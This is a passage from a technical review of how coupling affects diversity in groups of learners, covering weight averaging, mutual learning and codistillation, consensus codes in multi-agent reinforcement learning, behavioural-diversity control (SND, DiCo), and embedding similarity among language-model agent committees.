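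The timing of the pull matters as much as its strength. When the pull was applied only in the first half of training, the averaged network reached 80.2 per cent accuracy, about the same as with the pull applied throughout, but when it was applied only in the second half, accuracy was 1.1 per cent. Late in training the learning rate is small, which makes the pull weak, and a weak pull apparently cannot bring networks back together once they have settled into incompatible solutions.

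Stopping the averaging halfway through training may even help. When every network was replaced with the average only in the first half, the final averaged network reached 81.0 per cent accuracy, against 80.5 when replacement continued throughout. In a related variant that averages random pairs, the figures were 81.2 and 80.6. These are again single runs, but the networks presumably used the second half to learn different things while staying close enough to one another for averaging to work.

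Giving all five networks the same starting weights changed their mean accuracy by only 0.04 points. Unlike elastic averaging, PAPA therefore did not depend on a shared start.

### Disagreement between workers training one model

In decentralised training, many workers train one shared model, and their weights differ only as a side effect of reducing communication. Kong and colleagues asked how much the weights can differ without harming training. Each worker calculates its gradient at its own weights, not at the average of all the workers' weights, so the gradient is slightly wrong for the shared model. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, this error is at most L times the worker's distance from the average. The error does little harm if it is small compared with the true gradient or with the random noise already present in training.

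They make this precise with a critical consensus distance. In theory, training converges as fast as with exact averaging if, at every step,

(consensus distance)² ≤ ησ² / (Ln) + ‖∇f(x̄)‖² / (8L²)

where η is the learning rate, σ² the noise in each worker's gradient, n the number of workers, and ‖∇f(x̄)‖ the steepness of the loss at the average weights. The right-hand side is greater than zero as long as there is noise or a slope left, so perfect agreement is not necessary.

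The learning rate, η, determines which stage of training is most at risk. Kong and colleagues show that the squared distance that normally builds up between workers grows with η², while the noise part of the limit grows only with η. A high learning rate, as at the start of training, can therefore push the workers past the limit, and lowering it later can bring them back within the limit without extra communication. The theory covers training speed but not accuracy on new images. No one can calculate the limit for a real deep network, because L and σ² are unknown, so Kong and colleagues looked for it experimentally.

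In the experiments, a ring of 32 or 64 workers trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. The learning rate was cut tenfold halfway through training and again at three quarters, which divided training into three phases. In each run, the workers used gossip averaging with their ring neighbours in only one phase and averaged exactly across all workers in the other two, which isolated the effect of disagreement in that phase. To control the disagreement, they repeated the gossip averaging until their consensus distance fell to a target. The target was the largest distance that arose without control, half of it, or a quarter of it.

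The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs. Exact averaging in all phases gave 92.82 ± 0.27 with 32 workers and 92.71 ± 0.11 with 64.

| Phase using the ring | Workers | No control | Half the distance | A quarter of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | 91.78 ± 0.35 | 92.36 ± 0.21 | 92.74 ± 0.10 |
| First | 64 | 90.31 ± 0.12 | 92.18 ± 0.07 | 92.45 ± 0.17 |
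| Second | 32 | 93.04 ± 0.01 | 92.99 ± 0.30 | 92.87 ± 0.11 |
| Second | 64 | 93.14 ± 0.04 | 92.94 ± 0.10 | 92.79 ± 0.07 |
| Third | 32 | 92.60 ± 0.00 | 92.82 ± 0.21 | 92.85 ± 0.24 |
| Third | 64 | 92.23 ± 0.12 | 92.50 ± 0.09 | 92.60 ± 0.10 |

Early disagreement between workers harms performance. With 64 workers, leaving it uncontrolled in the first phase lowered the score by 2.4 points compared with exact averaging, and cutting the distance between workers to a quarter recovered most of that loss. With 32 workers, cutting the distance to a quarter was enough to match exact averaging. Cutting it to an eighth and a sixteenth gave 92.77 and 92.72, which is no further gain, as the idea of a critical distance predicts. The damage also lasts, since extending the first phase from 150 to 250 passes added at most 0.31 points, about half the gain from halving the distance.

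The apparent benefit of disagreement in the second phase is less certain. With 32 workers, the uncontrolled ring beat exact averaging by 0.22 points, but the exact-averaging result varied by 0.27 between runs. The evidence is stronger with 64 workers, where the gain was 0.43 points and the standard deviations were 0.04 and 0.11. Accuracy also rose steadily with distance for both worker counts.

But the gain did not appear reliably in other experiments. When Kong and colleagues switched off momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent that carries over part of the previous step, the 32-worker ring and exact averaging both gave 90.64 per cent, and the results with 64 workers differed by only 0.05 percentage points. On a reduced-size version of ImageNet, disagreement in the corresponding phase made no difference beyond the variation between runs. Disagreement in the middle of training is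 therefore mostly harmless, and perhaps slightly useful in some set-ups.

Kong and colleagues attribute the gain, where it occurs, to noise. Small differences between the workers perturb the shared model, which can help it settle on a solution that works better on new pictures. This could happen even if no worker had learned anything the others hadn't. Consensus distance is measured on weights, so it doesn't show whether the workers misclassify different pictures.

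In practice, it is best to concentrate communication early in training. With 32 workers, tight control in the first phase followed by an uncontrolled ring gave 92.81 per cent, the same as exact averaging throughout. This agrees with the timing results for PAPA, even though the two methods have opposite goals. In both cases, the workers or networks had to stay close at the start, but loosening the coupling later did little harm.

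### Coupling the predictions

Coupling outputs avoids the problem of incompatible weights, because the probability of "bicycle" means the same thing in every network. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, extend the mutual learning described earlier from two networks to larger groups. For network k in a group of K, the loss is

own loss + (1/(K − 1)) × sum over peers l of KL(pₗ‖pₖ)

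where pₖ is the network's list of class probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To see how this pulls, take the slope of the penalty with respect to the scores that the network converts into probabilities. With the peers' predictions held fixed for the update, as in their algorithm, the slope for each class is

pₖ − (average probability that the peers give the class)

This has the same form as the pull towards the average in the first section. If a network gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.7 and its peers give it 0.1 on average, the penalty pushes the score for "bicycle" down with a strength of 0.6.

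On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-32 trained alone reached 69.0 per cent accuracy, and two trained together reached 71.2 and 70.8. When a ResNet-32 was paired with a much larger network, WRN-28-10, the ResNet-32 gained 1.7 points, but the larger network improved only from 78.7 to 79.0. Zhang and colleagues argue that the networks, none of which starts out trained, can learn from one another because they soon agree on the correct label for each training picture but differ on which wrong classes are next most likely. By matching one another's predictions, they learn, for instance, that a particular bicycle looks somewhat like a motorcycle.

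As evidence, they compared the entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely a network spreads its probabilities. Average entropy on the training pictures was 1.71 after mutual learning and 0.26 after independent training. They also added random noise to the trained weights. This raised the training loss much more for the independently trained network than for the mutually trained one, which suggests that mutual learning found a solution less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

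They also report that matching the peers' average prediction works worse than matching each peer separately, which is harder to explain. As the formulas stand, both methods should produce the same update, because the slope above depends only on the peers' average. The difference must come from some other detail of the experiment or from chance.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that mutual learning reduces diversity, and say that they want a single good network rather than a diverse ensemble. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Online Knowledge Distillation with Diverse Peers*, compared mutually trained networks with independent ones. On CIFAR-100 with DenseNet, another standard design, mutual learning cut the average error of individual networks from 28.97 to 26.64 per cent but raised the ensemble's error from 24.67 to 25.70 per cent. The ensemble did worse because combining mutually trained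 networks removed only 0.94 points of error, while combining independent ones removed 4.30. On CIFAR-10, mutual learning also made the ensemble worse for four of the five designs they tested.

### When the ensemble breaks even

The effect varies between setups. Chen and colleagues also tested networks that share their first layers and then split into four branches. They compared independently trained branches with two earlier methods, CL-ILR and ONE, in which the branches learn from the group's combined predictions. The percentage errors on CIFAR-100 were as follows.

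| Design | Measure | Independent branches | CL-ILR | ONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | Average branch | 27.84 | 27.44 | 26.50 |
| ResNet-32 | Ensemble | 23.74 | 27.01 | 24.90 |
| ResNet-110 | Average branch | 23.54 | 21.56 | 21.67 |
| ResNet-110 | Ensemble | 20.18 | 20.19 | 20.14 |

With ResNet-32, coupling slightly improved each branch but clearly worsened the ensemble. With the deeper ResNet-110, coupling improved the branches by about two points, and the coupled and independent ensembles performed about equally well, much as the linear model would predict. Even with ResNet-110, agreement among the four coupled branches is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

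Zhang and colleagues found that ensembles of mutually trained networks beat ensembles of independently trained ones on Market-1501, a task of recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. The training set is small, and mutual learning gave individual networks an unusually large boost, raising the task's main score from 46.1 to 52.2 for networks with no prior training. Coupling helps an ensemble when the members' gains outweigh their lost diversity, which is more likely when each member would learn poorly alone. The ensembles joined the networks' feature lists for matching instead of voting, so the result does not carry over directly to majority decisions.

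### Keeping peers different

Chen and colleagues tracked the distance between the branches' predictions throughout training. It was tiny at the start, because untrained branches all give vague predictions, and then rose quickly for every method. Under CL-ILR and ONE it soon dropped, and it rose again, more slowly, only after the learning rate fell halfway through training. Similar predictions at one point in training can mean either that the branches have learned little or that coupling has drawn them together after they had begun to differ.

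Their own method, OKDDip, gives each peer a different target. Each peer learns how much weight to put on every member's predictions, including its own, so a weak peer can learn from a strong one that largely ignores it. An extra network, the group leader, learns from the plain average of the peers' predictions and is the only network used after training. For ResNet-110, the distance between peers stayed close to that between independent branches.

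With ResNet-32, the OKDDip ensemble had an error of 23.45 per cent, slightly below the 23.74 per cent for independent branches, despite having one fewer member. Giving all peers the same plain average as a target raised the leader's error from 25.63 to 26.35 per cent. Random weights raised it to 28.24 per cent, so giving peers different targets helps only if the weights are well chosen.

Chen and colleagues point out that a peer can reduce its matching penalty to zero by putting all the weight on itself, so that it learns independently. The learned weights can therefore preserve diversity partly by switching off the coupling. That is acceptable if the goal is a good leader, but it means the method trades off sharing against independence.

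In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018) describe codistillation, in which each copy of a model learns to match the average prediction of the others. They add this term only once training is well under way, because early predictions are of little use as targets and the delay keeps the models different for longer. This is the opposite of the advice for weights, where early closeness was essential. Predictions can be coupled late because they remain comparable however far apart the weights have drifted.

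Coupling predictions also works when workers use out-of-date copies of their peers. Workers occasionally save their weights, and other workers load these copies to calculate what their peers would predict. In one set-up, Anil and colleagues found little or no harm from using predictions that were tens of thousands of updates old. They report that codistillation let them use extra machines to fit very large datasets about twice as fast, after adding machines to ordinary training had stopped helping.

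Some of the similarity reported with codistillation is deliberate. When companies retrain a model, the new version often answers many individual cases differently, even if its overall accuracy is the same. Codistillation reduces this churn by making each training run depend less on its own random accidents. The old and new versions become more alike even though they come from separate runs that exchange nothing and have no consensus term between them. An observer who compared only the final predictions could easily mistake this similarity for the effect of coupling.

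### Training through the average

The joint training described in the previous section, in which all members train on the loss of their averaged output, contains no consensus term, since nothing penalises the members for differing. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, show that it still removes a source of diversity. If μ is the average of N outputs x₁ to x_N, and ℓ is the loss of μ, then

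∂ℓ/∂xᵢ = (1/N) × ∂ℓ/∂μ

The right-hand side is the same for every member, so each output receives the same correction no matter how well that member did.

Suppose three digit classifiers give the correct digit probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If each is trained separately with the log loss, the size of the gradient on each probability is one divided by that probability. The gradients are then about 1.1, 1.1 and 5, so the third network gets by far the strongest correction. If the loss is applied to their average probability of 0.67 instead, the gradient on each probability is 0.5. The weight updates still differ, because the same gradient passes through different networks, but that gradient doesn't depend on which network made the mistake.

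Lee and colleagues compared separate training with two forms of joint training, one that averages the raw scores and one that averages the probabilities. The figures are test accuracies in per cent for ensembles of four networks on the CIFAR datasets and five on ImageNet.

| Data | Single network | Ensemble trained separately | Trained on average scores | Trained on average probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
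| CIFAR-10 | 77.06 | 80.72 | 79.32 | 77.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.19 | 66.51 | 65.77 | 62.77 |
| ImageNet | 56.79 | 59.94 | 56.56 | 49.81 |

Separate training did better in every case, even though joint training directly optimized the quantity the test measured. On ImageNet, both jointly trained ensembles did worse than a single network. Lee and colleagues attribute joint training's poor results to numerical instability as well as lost diversity. The instability arises especially when probabilities are averaged, because gradients become unreliable for probabilities near 0 or 1. Even a high measured spread would not have ruled out lost diversity, because of the learner collusion described in the previous section.

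Extreme specialisation also works badly. Lee and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 so that only the network with the lowest loss on a picture learned from it. The networks specialised in different classes, and at least one of them was right for 93.1 per cent of test pictures, compared with 89.8 per cent when the networks were trained separately. But each specialist was right for only 19 to 27 per cent of pictures overall, and averaging their predictions gave the right answer for just 28.4 per cent, even though at least one network usually had it.

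Lee and colleagues also varied which layers the ensemble members shared. Sharing a layer is the limit of very strong coupling, applied only to that layer. They used five copies of a network similar to AlexNet, an early image classifier. With no shared layers, the ensemble reached 59.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. Sharing the first layer gave 59.6 per cent and sharing the first two gave 59.3, both within the variation between runs. Accuracy then fell to 58.4 per cent with three shared layers, 57.7 with four and 55.3 with five, which was below the 56.8 per cent of a single network.

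A second design tolerated more sharing. Sharing the first layer raised the accuracy of a four-member ensemble from 64.1 to 65.5 per cent, and sharing many more layers did no harm. Early layers mostly detect simple patterns such as edges, which every member needs in much the same form, and shared layers learn from the errors of all the members. In the AlexNet-like network, the useful differences between members were in the later layers.

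## What happens when reinforcement-learning teams share representations?

In the previous section's experiments, the networks in a group saw the same kinds of pictures. Members of a reinforcement-learning team usually see different parts of one situation, so coupling can also help them interpret it the same way. In a StarCraft battle, for example, a marine may see four enemies, while a medivac, an aircraft that heals, sees only the wounded marines beside it. Whether they should attack or withdraw depends on the whole battlefield, which neither can see, but making the same choice is better than the marine charging while the medivac retreats.

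Each unit acts on a policy, a function that takes the unit's observation and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. The software can use the full state of the battlefield during training to judge how well the team did, but each policy receives only its own unit's observation during play.

Agents that can exchange messages during play can pool what they know. In *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (2025), agents estimate the hidden state through social learning, taking one social-learning step for each policy-learning step. In other teams, agents seek consensus on an estimate of the team's reward. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this approach as less effective than central training because agreement takes time. COLA, Xu and colleagues' consensus-learning method from the first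 section, needs no messages during play.

### One code from different views

COLA trains two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. Each takes one agent's observation and gives a probability for each of K codes. The student learns by gradient descent, and the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. At each moment in training, the loss compares every pair of different agents a and b:

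L = sum over a ≠ b of H(P_T(oₐ), P_S(o_b))

Here oₐ is what agent a observes, P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and H is the cross-entropy, −Σ P_T log P_S. The loss is low when the student, given one agent's view, predicts the code the teacher assigns to another agent's view.

With the teacher held fixed, the slope of this loss with respect to the student's scores for agent b is proportional to

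P_S(o_b) − average of P_T(oₐ) over b's teammates

This draws predictions together, as mutual learning does. If the student gives code 2 a probability of 0.3 from the medivac's view, and the teacher gives it an average probability of 0.8 from the other units' views, training raises the student's probability for code 2. In these formulas, a single student network processes every agent's observation, so the loss aligns that network's outputs for different views rather than the hidden states of separately trained networks. Xu and colleagues exclude dead units from the loss because their observations are all zeros and no longer reflect the battle.

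Assigning the same code to every situation would also satisfy the loss, which is the constant-output collapse described earlier. COLA guards against this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's scores before turning them into probabilities, a step called centring. If the teacher scored four codes 5, 1, 1 and 1 on every input, the average would come to match those scores, and subtracting it would remove the first code's advantage. Centring alone pushes the teacher towards equal probabilities for all codes, which are just as uninformative. Dividing the scores by a small number, called the temperature, can counter this by magnifying the remaining differences between inputs.

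During play, each agent represents the student's most probable code as a list of K numbers, with a one at the code's position and zeros elsewhere. An extra layer compresses this list, and the policy receives the result alongside the agent's own observation.

An agent calculates its code from its own observation, so during play the code gives the agent no information that it couldn't have worked out alone. It does add a summary that the agent's teammates have probably reached too. To match across views, the code has to leave out anything that only one agent can see. For example, an enemy visible only to the marine cannot reliably change the medivac's code. The marine can still react to that enemy because its policy also receives its full observation.

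### What COLA improved

Xu and colleagues added COLA to two existing methods. For three small tasks with moving particles, they used MADDPG, which trains a separate policy for each agent. For six StarCraft battles and three football drills, they used QMIX, which estimates the value of each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team. They compared the QMIX version with plain QMIX and several more elaborate related methods.

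The COLA paper reports the gains as learning curves, without a table of final scores. COLA did better than plain MADDPG on all three particle tasks, each run from five random starts. In StarCraft it improved on QMIX slightly in the easy battles and more clearly in harder ones. In football it led in almost every comparison, especially in the corner-kick drill, where the other players have to fit their movements to the kicker's.

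Extra network capacity probably does not explain COLA's improvement. The parts of COLA that learn from reward are 5 per cent larger than QMIX, while those of the rival methods are 61 to 273 per cent larger. However, these figures seem to leave out the network that produces the codes, which does not learn from reward.

The best number of codes depended on the task. In an easy battle, agents learned faster with few codes, and 32 codes gave the worst results of the four settings tried. In a very hard battle, 16 or 32 codes did much better than 4 or 8. Agents with too few codes have to treat situations that call for different responses as the same. If there are too many, each code presumably comes up too rarely for agents to learn how to respond to it.

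### Adding a memory

The codes in COLA come from a single moment, which may not show where things are heading. *Hierarchical Consensus-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Cooperation Tasks* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adds codes calculated from several past observations, which can capture how fast teammates are moving. Its method, HC-MARL, then uses attention, a learned weighting, to set how much the short-term and long-term codes count. For example, a robot needs the short-term code to avoid an imminent collision and the long-term code to divide up a search area with its teammates.

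Feng and colleagues compared HC-MARL with two standard methods, MAPPO and HAPPO, on three simulated robot tasks. The table shows how many steps ten robots needed after training, with standard errors.

| Task | MAPPO | HAPPO | HC-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a moving target | 520 ± 60 | 530 ± 60 | 450 ± 55 |
| Meeting at an unspecified place | 670 ± 35 | 695 ± 45 | 620 ± 45 |
| Passing obstacles to a goal | 960 ± 60 | 890 ± 75 | 700 ± 65 |

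HC-MARL showed a clear gain only in the obstacle task, where it needed 27 per cent fewer steps than MAPPO and 21 per cent fewer than HAPPO. Feng and colleagues quote larger reductions in their text, of 30 and 40 per cent. In the other two tasks, the differences were within about one or two standard errors. With small physical robots, HC-MARL needed 10 to 19 per cent fewer steps in those two tasks and reduced the distance travelled in the obstacle task by 30 to 34 per cent.

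Feng and colleagues also ran HC-MARL on the meeting task with a single code, which carries no information because it is always the same. Rewards were lower than with 4, 8 or 16 codes, so the codes themselves contribute something. Five layers of history worked better than one or ten. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from agreement, because HC-MARL also has a memory, while Feng and colleagues describe the standard methods as choosing actions from the current observation alone. A fair test would give the policies the same history without aligning the codes. They also did not compare HC-MARL directly with COLA.

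Both groups of researchers measured success by reward, matches won, steps or distance. Neither measured whether the agents behaved more alike, or shared more mistakes, than agents without the codes. Later work has used similar measures. *SCALE-COMM* (2026) trains agents' messages to line up in a shared space and evaluates the team by its deliveries and how fully it uses its agents. The published gains therefore show that a common code can help a team, but not how it affects the team's diversity.

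### Sharing a reading without sharing a role

Agents can agree about a situation and still respond to it differently. If five football players all recognise that the opponents are attacking on the left, the goalkeeper should guard the goal, a defender should close in, and a forward should wait for a pass. Agent i chooses its action from πᵢ(oᵢ, c), where c is the common code, so agents that share c can still have different observations oᵢ and policies πᵢ.

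Xu and colleagues give an example from a StarCraft battle with marines, marauders and a medivac. In one situation that shared a code, the medivac and marauders moved back, and in another the units moved off in two directions. These are illustrations, not measurements, but they show that units can act differently under the same code.

*Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) deliberately separates the shared representation from each agent's action. It covers settings such as taxi dispatch, where one operator sees everything and directs all the vehicles. The system first forms a shared internal state that encodes a team strategy, then uses that state to choose each vehicle's action separately, so the actions are coordinated but can differ.

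Agents may not need to represent the whole situation in the same way. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) contrasts full alignment with sufficiency, where agents share only what their task requires. It also points to methods that compare agents through their relations to a common set of reference examples. These methods still work when equivalent networks have rotated hidden states, because agents can describe an input by its similarity to each example, whatever internal coordinates they use.

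If two agents have the same policy and observation, a common code cannot help them choose different roles, because both receive the same code. They need something else that distinguishes them.

### One policy for the whole team

The strongest form of coupling between policies is full parameter sharing, in which one network controls every agent. In Hanzely and Richtárik's formula, the agents' weights converge to a single shared set as λ grows without limit. Parameter sharing is popular because every agent's experience trains the same network, so the team learns quickly from less data. But two agents that receive the same input have the same hidden state and action probabilities.

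Agents that share parameters can still behave differently if their inputs differ. An engineer can include a different number in each agent's observation so that the network learns a separate role for each. Agents can also work out their roles from what they see. Even so, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Encouraging metric-aware diversity in contrastive representation space*, report that these agents often learn similar behaviour, which makes them worse at exploring.

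Agents that infer their roles from their input can also lose those roles when the input changes. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) trained simulated football teams with a large, slow goalkeeper, average defenders and small, fast attackers. Players that shared a policy inferred their roles from their starting positions. When the researchers lined them up in random order, these players all adopted the same strategy regardless of their bodies. Players with individual components in their policies kept their roles wherever they started.

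A larger shared network may not help. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested a single policy on a task whose successive phases each needed different behaviour. Its performance fell as the number of phases grew, while separate policies for each phase held steady. Making the network wider or deeper did not close the gap, and eight layers did worse than six, so the difficulty was in training rather than capacity. The policy was shared across phases rather than teammates, but a team policy with many roles might face the same problem.

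### Measuring and setting behavioural diversity

To study how much sharing is too much, researchers need a measure of how differently the agents behave. System Neural Diversity (SND), which Bettini et al. (2025), in *System Neural Diversity*, present as showing what reward alone does not, gives every agent the same observation and compares the actions they would take. It averages the distance between their action distributions over all pairs of agents and a large set of observations:

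SND = average over pairs (i, j) and observations o of W₂(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o))

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become another. For actions that follow independent normal distributions with means μ and standard deviations σ, it is

W₂ = √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖²)

Suppose three agents would push with average forces of 0, 0 and 3 in the same position, with equal standard deviations. The pairwise distances are 0, 3 and 3, so their average, the SND, is 2. Three agents that each differed from the others by 2 would have the same SND, so researchers have to look at the separate pairs to tell whether one agent is unusual or all of them differ.

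SND measures differences between agents' policies, so two players that share one policy score zero even if one is running left and the other right. Each would do what the other is doing if they swapped places. SND compares the policies' outputs, so it gives no direct information about hidden states. It also doesn't show whether the differences are useful.

Earlier methods encouraged diversity by adding a reward or a loss term for it, which changes what the agents are trying to achieve. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Diversity Control (DiCo), which instead builds a chosen level of SND into the policies:

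πᵢ(o) = π_h(o) + (target SND / current SND) × dᵢ(o)

where π_h is a component that all agents share, and dᵢ is agent i's own deviation from it. The current SND is that of the deviations before scaling.

Suppose three agents' deviations are −1, 0 and 1. The distances between them are 1, 1 and 2, so the current SND, which is the average distance, is 4/3. A target of 0.2 gives a scaling factor of 0.15, so the deviations become −0.15, 0 and 0.15, and the average distance becomes 0.2. In training, *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a running estimate of the current SND, which changes gradually as new observations come in.

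DiCo scales each agent's deviation from the average, much as a consensus term does. In the linear model of the second section, a consensus term multiplies every deviation by 1/(1 + λ), and the engineer finds out afterwards how much diversity is left. With DiCo, the engineer chooses the amount of diversity, which determines the multiplier. DiCo's multiplier can also exceed one, which pushes the agents apart. A diversity target of zero removes the deviations and leaves full parameter sharing.

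### When varied teams do better

Bettini and colleagues used DiCo to compare football teams at different levels of diversity. The players had identical bodies and shared a single reward, mainly for goals scored and conceded. Their opponents followed hand-written rules. In two-against-two matches, fully shared policies usually led both players to chase the ball. Players who could not kick and had to push the ball with their bodies did best with a target SND of 0.2 and worse with targets of 0.1 and 0.5. Teams with no limit on diversity did better than teams with fully shared policies but worse than those with a target of 0.2.

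The results were similar with five players a side. Without kicking, teams with controlled diversity reached an average score of about 1, meaning they scored in nearly every match, while teams with shared policies averaged 0.75. One player learned to stay near the goal and block attacks without being told to. With kicking, teams with no limit on diversity became so diverse that they failed to learn the task, apparently because each player had to learn common skills such as dribbling on its own. Each setting had only three training runs, so the exact best diversity targets are uncertain.

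Bettini and colleagues then played their best varied team against their best identical one. Both had scored in almost every match against the rule-based opponents, so their training rewards did not show which was better. Over 10,000 matches, the varied team won 50.6 per cent and had more of the ball. Because matches could end in draws, this advantage was bigger than it may seem. The test compared only one pair of trained teams, but it shows that teams with equal rewards can still perform differently against a new opponent. The reward comparisons for COLA and HC-MARL could also leave out such differences.

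Diversity also helped when rewards were rare. In another task, four agents started at a crossroads and could see only their immediate surroundings. The team earned a reward only when an agent found food at the end of a corridor, and one corridor was three times as long as the shortest. Only teams with a high minimum level of diversity found all the food. Giving each agent an identifying number helped agents with a shared policy split up, but they learned more slowly and collected less food than the diverse teams. Agents that explore in the same way keep finding the same things, so sharing a policy can prevent a team from finding evidence that would improve that policy.

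To test repeated disruption, Bettini and colleagues linked a large agent and a small one with a joint and had them pass through a wall with two gaps. At first both agents fitted through either gap, and teams with separate policies learned to behave almost identically. After 100 training rounds, the researchers narrowed one gap, and both these teams and those with a shared policy began to fail about half the time. The teams with separate policies became more diverse and learned to send the large agent through the wide gap. The teams with a shared policy never learned to do this, presumably because the policy could not distinguish between the two agents.

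At round 700, the researchers widened the gap again. Both teams returned to full performance, but the SND of the team with separate policies stayed high. When the gap narrowed a second time at round 900, that team's reward did not drop, while the other team failed as before. The extra diversity did not increase reward while the gap was wide, so an engineer looking only at reward could have removed it.

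Finding a useful level of diversity takes trial and error. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used DiCo as a comparison method in six environments and had to try a range of diversity targets in each. It also notes that DiCo ties differences to fixed agents, which may not suit tasks where an agent needs to change roles partway through.

### Rewards that favour difference or sameness

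Whether variety helps depends partly on how the team's reward combines the agents' efforts. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, study teams in which each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One rule combines the agents' efforts on each task into a task score, and another combines the task scores into the team's reward. They define the benefit of variety as the best reward a team can get when its members may divide their effort differently, minus the best it can get when they must all divide it the same way.

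Suppose two agents have two goals to reach. Each goal's score is the larger of the two agents' efforts toward it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If both agents must act alike, the best they can do is split their effort evenly between the goals, which makes both scores and the reward 0.5. If they may differ, each takes one goal, which raises both scores and the reward to 1, a gain of 0.5.

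Amir and colleagues proved a general version of this. Variety helps when a task's score rises as effort on it is concentrated in fewer agents, and a higher score on any task always raises the team's reward. The exception is when the best uniform plan is for everyone to work on one task. If a task's score is highest when the agents contribute equally, variety adds nothing. The researchers then trained agents to move towards two goals, and measured each agent's effort on a goal by how close it was to that goal relative to the other goal. The table compares teams with separate networks to teams with a shared one.

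| What the reward requires | Predicted benefit of variety | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|
| An agent at every goal | 0.5 | 0.21 ± 0.03 |
| An agent at as many goals as possible | 0.5 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
| At least one agent at one goal | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| All agents at the same goal | 0 | −0.08 ± 0.06 |

The predictions assume that agents can divide their effort instantly, so the predicted values differ in size from those for agents that have to travel. The theory was right about where variety would help, but it could not predict the negative value in the last row. A team that is free to differ can always choose to act alike, so its best possible reward is never lower than that of a team that must act alike.

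A shared policy can perform better in practice because it is easier to learn. When all agents must pick the same goal, separate networks each have to learn the same choice, while a shared network learns it once for all of them. In a simpler game where eight agents had to agree on one of eight tasks, separate networks ended up 0.75 behind the shared network on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Amir and colleagues expect more training to close such gaps. When training is limited, though, the shared policy is still the better choice for these tasks.

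In a game of tag with two chasers and two runners, whether sharing a network helped depended on how the team was rewarded. When the team was rewarded only for catching both runners, its reward was 3.47 higher with separate networks than with a shared one. When catching either runner was enough, its reward was 0.30 lower with separate networks. A consensus term on the policies would therefore probably save training time in the second version, but would work against the division of labour needed in the first.

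The extra reward from separate networks also depends on what the agents can see. Amir and colleagues gave agents with a shared network a sensor for nearby teammates. As they increased the sensor's range, the advantage of separate networks disappeared, because the agents could see one another and head for different goals. Agents can share all their weights and still divide the work if their observations differ.

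### Similar within groups, different between them

Some tasks reward both sameness and difference. If six pursuers chase two runners, those chasing the same runner may need to move together, while the two groups need to go after different targets. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-level Behavioral Consistency for Inter-group and Intra-group Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt DiCo to this case. They calculate SND separately for pairs within a group and pairs from different groups, then scale every agent's deviation by

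target SND / (α × between-group SND + (1 − α) × within-group SND)

where α is a weight that adjusts during training.

The tests used five, six and seven pursuers against two runners, with at least four random starts. The grouping method earned more reward than DiCo in all three cases. In the examples shown, DiCo's pursuers sometimes left one runner alone or all crowded around the same one, while the grouped pursuers covered both. The two groups also behaved more differently from each other than under DiCo.

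The scaling formula cannot produce this pattern alone, because it multiplies every deviation by the same number. Suppose one group's deviations are 0 and 1 and the other's are 4 and 5. The average distance is 1 within groups and 4 between them. With α at 0.5 and a target of 1, the factor is 0.4, and the distances become 0.4 and 1.6. The average distance between groups is still four times the average distance within them, so any change in that ratio has to come from what the agents learn.

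For the same agents and target, DiCo would average all six pairs, get an SND of 3 and scale the deviations by one third. The distance between groups would be 1.33 instead of 1.6, and the distance within groups would also be smaller, at 0.33 instead of 0.4. A larger distance between groups could therefore arise simply because the new formula allows more diversity overall. Yang and colleagues report the distance between groups but not within them, so their results do not establish that members of the same group became more alike.

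## Do language-model agents become alike when they exchange views?

Language-model agents usually do become alike when they exchange views, at least in the scores and answers they give. Most of the evidence comes from agents that exchange messages, not from agents trained with a consensus term. The simulated footballers and StarCraft units in the previous section changed their weights as they learned, but in most groups of language-model agents the weights stay fixed and only the text in each agent's input changes.

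### Similarity before the first message

Copies of one model can be alike before they exchange views. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* tested three copies of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on 100 school-level maths questions from the GSM8K test. Although the copies had different roles (methodical solver, sceptical verifier and concise expert), the embeddings of their first rationales had a mean cosine similarity of 0.888.

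The study also reports the effective rank, an estimate of how many independent directions the three lists span. The calculation treats the lists as the rows of a table and finds the table's singular values, σ₁ to σ₃, which measure how far the rows extend in three perpendicular directions. With pⱼ as each singular value's share of their total, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

It is 1 if the lists are identical and 3 if they are perpendicular and equally long. The average was 2.17.

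Effective rank depends heavily on the formula, so a value near two doesn't necessarily mean that three agents hold two independent opinions. Three lists of equal length with pairwise similarities of exactly 0.888 have an effective rank of 2.22, but only 1.37 under some versions of the measure that square the singular values first. The similarity also depends on the encoder, and a different one gave 0.908. Neither effective rank nor similarity measures how often the agents make the same mistake.

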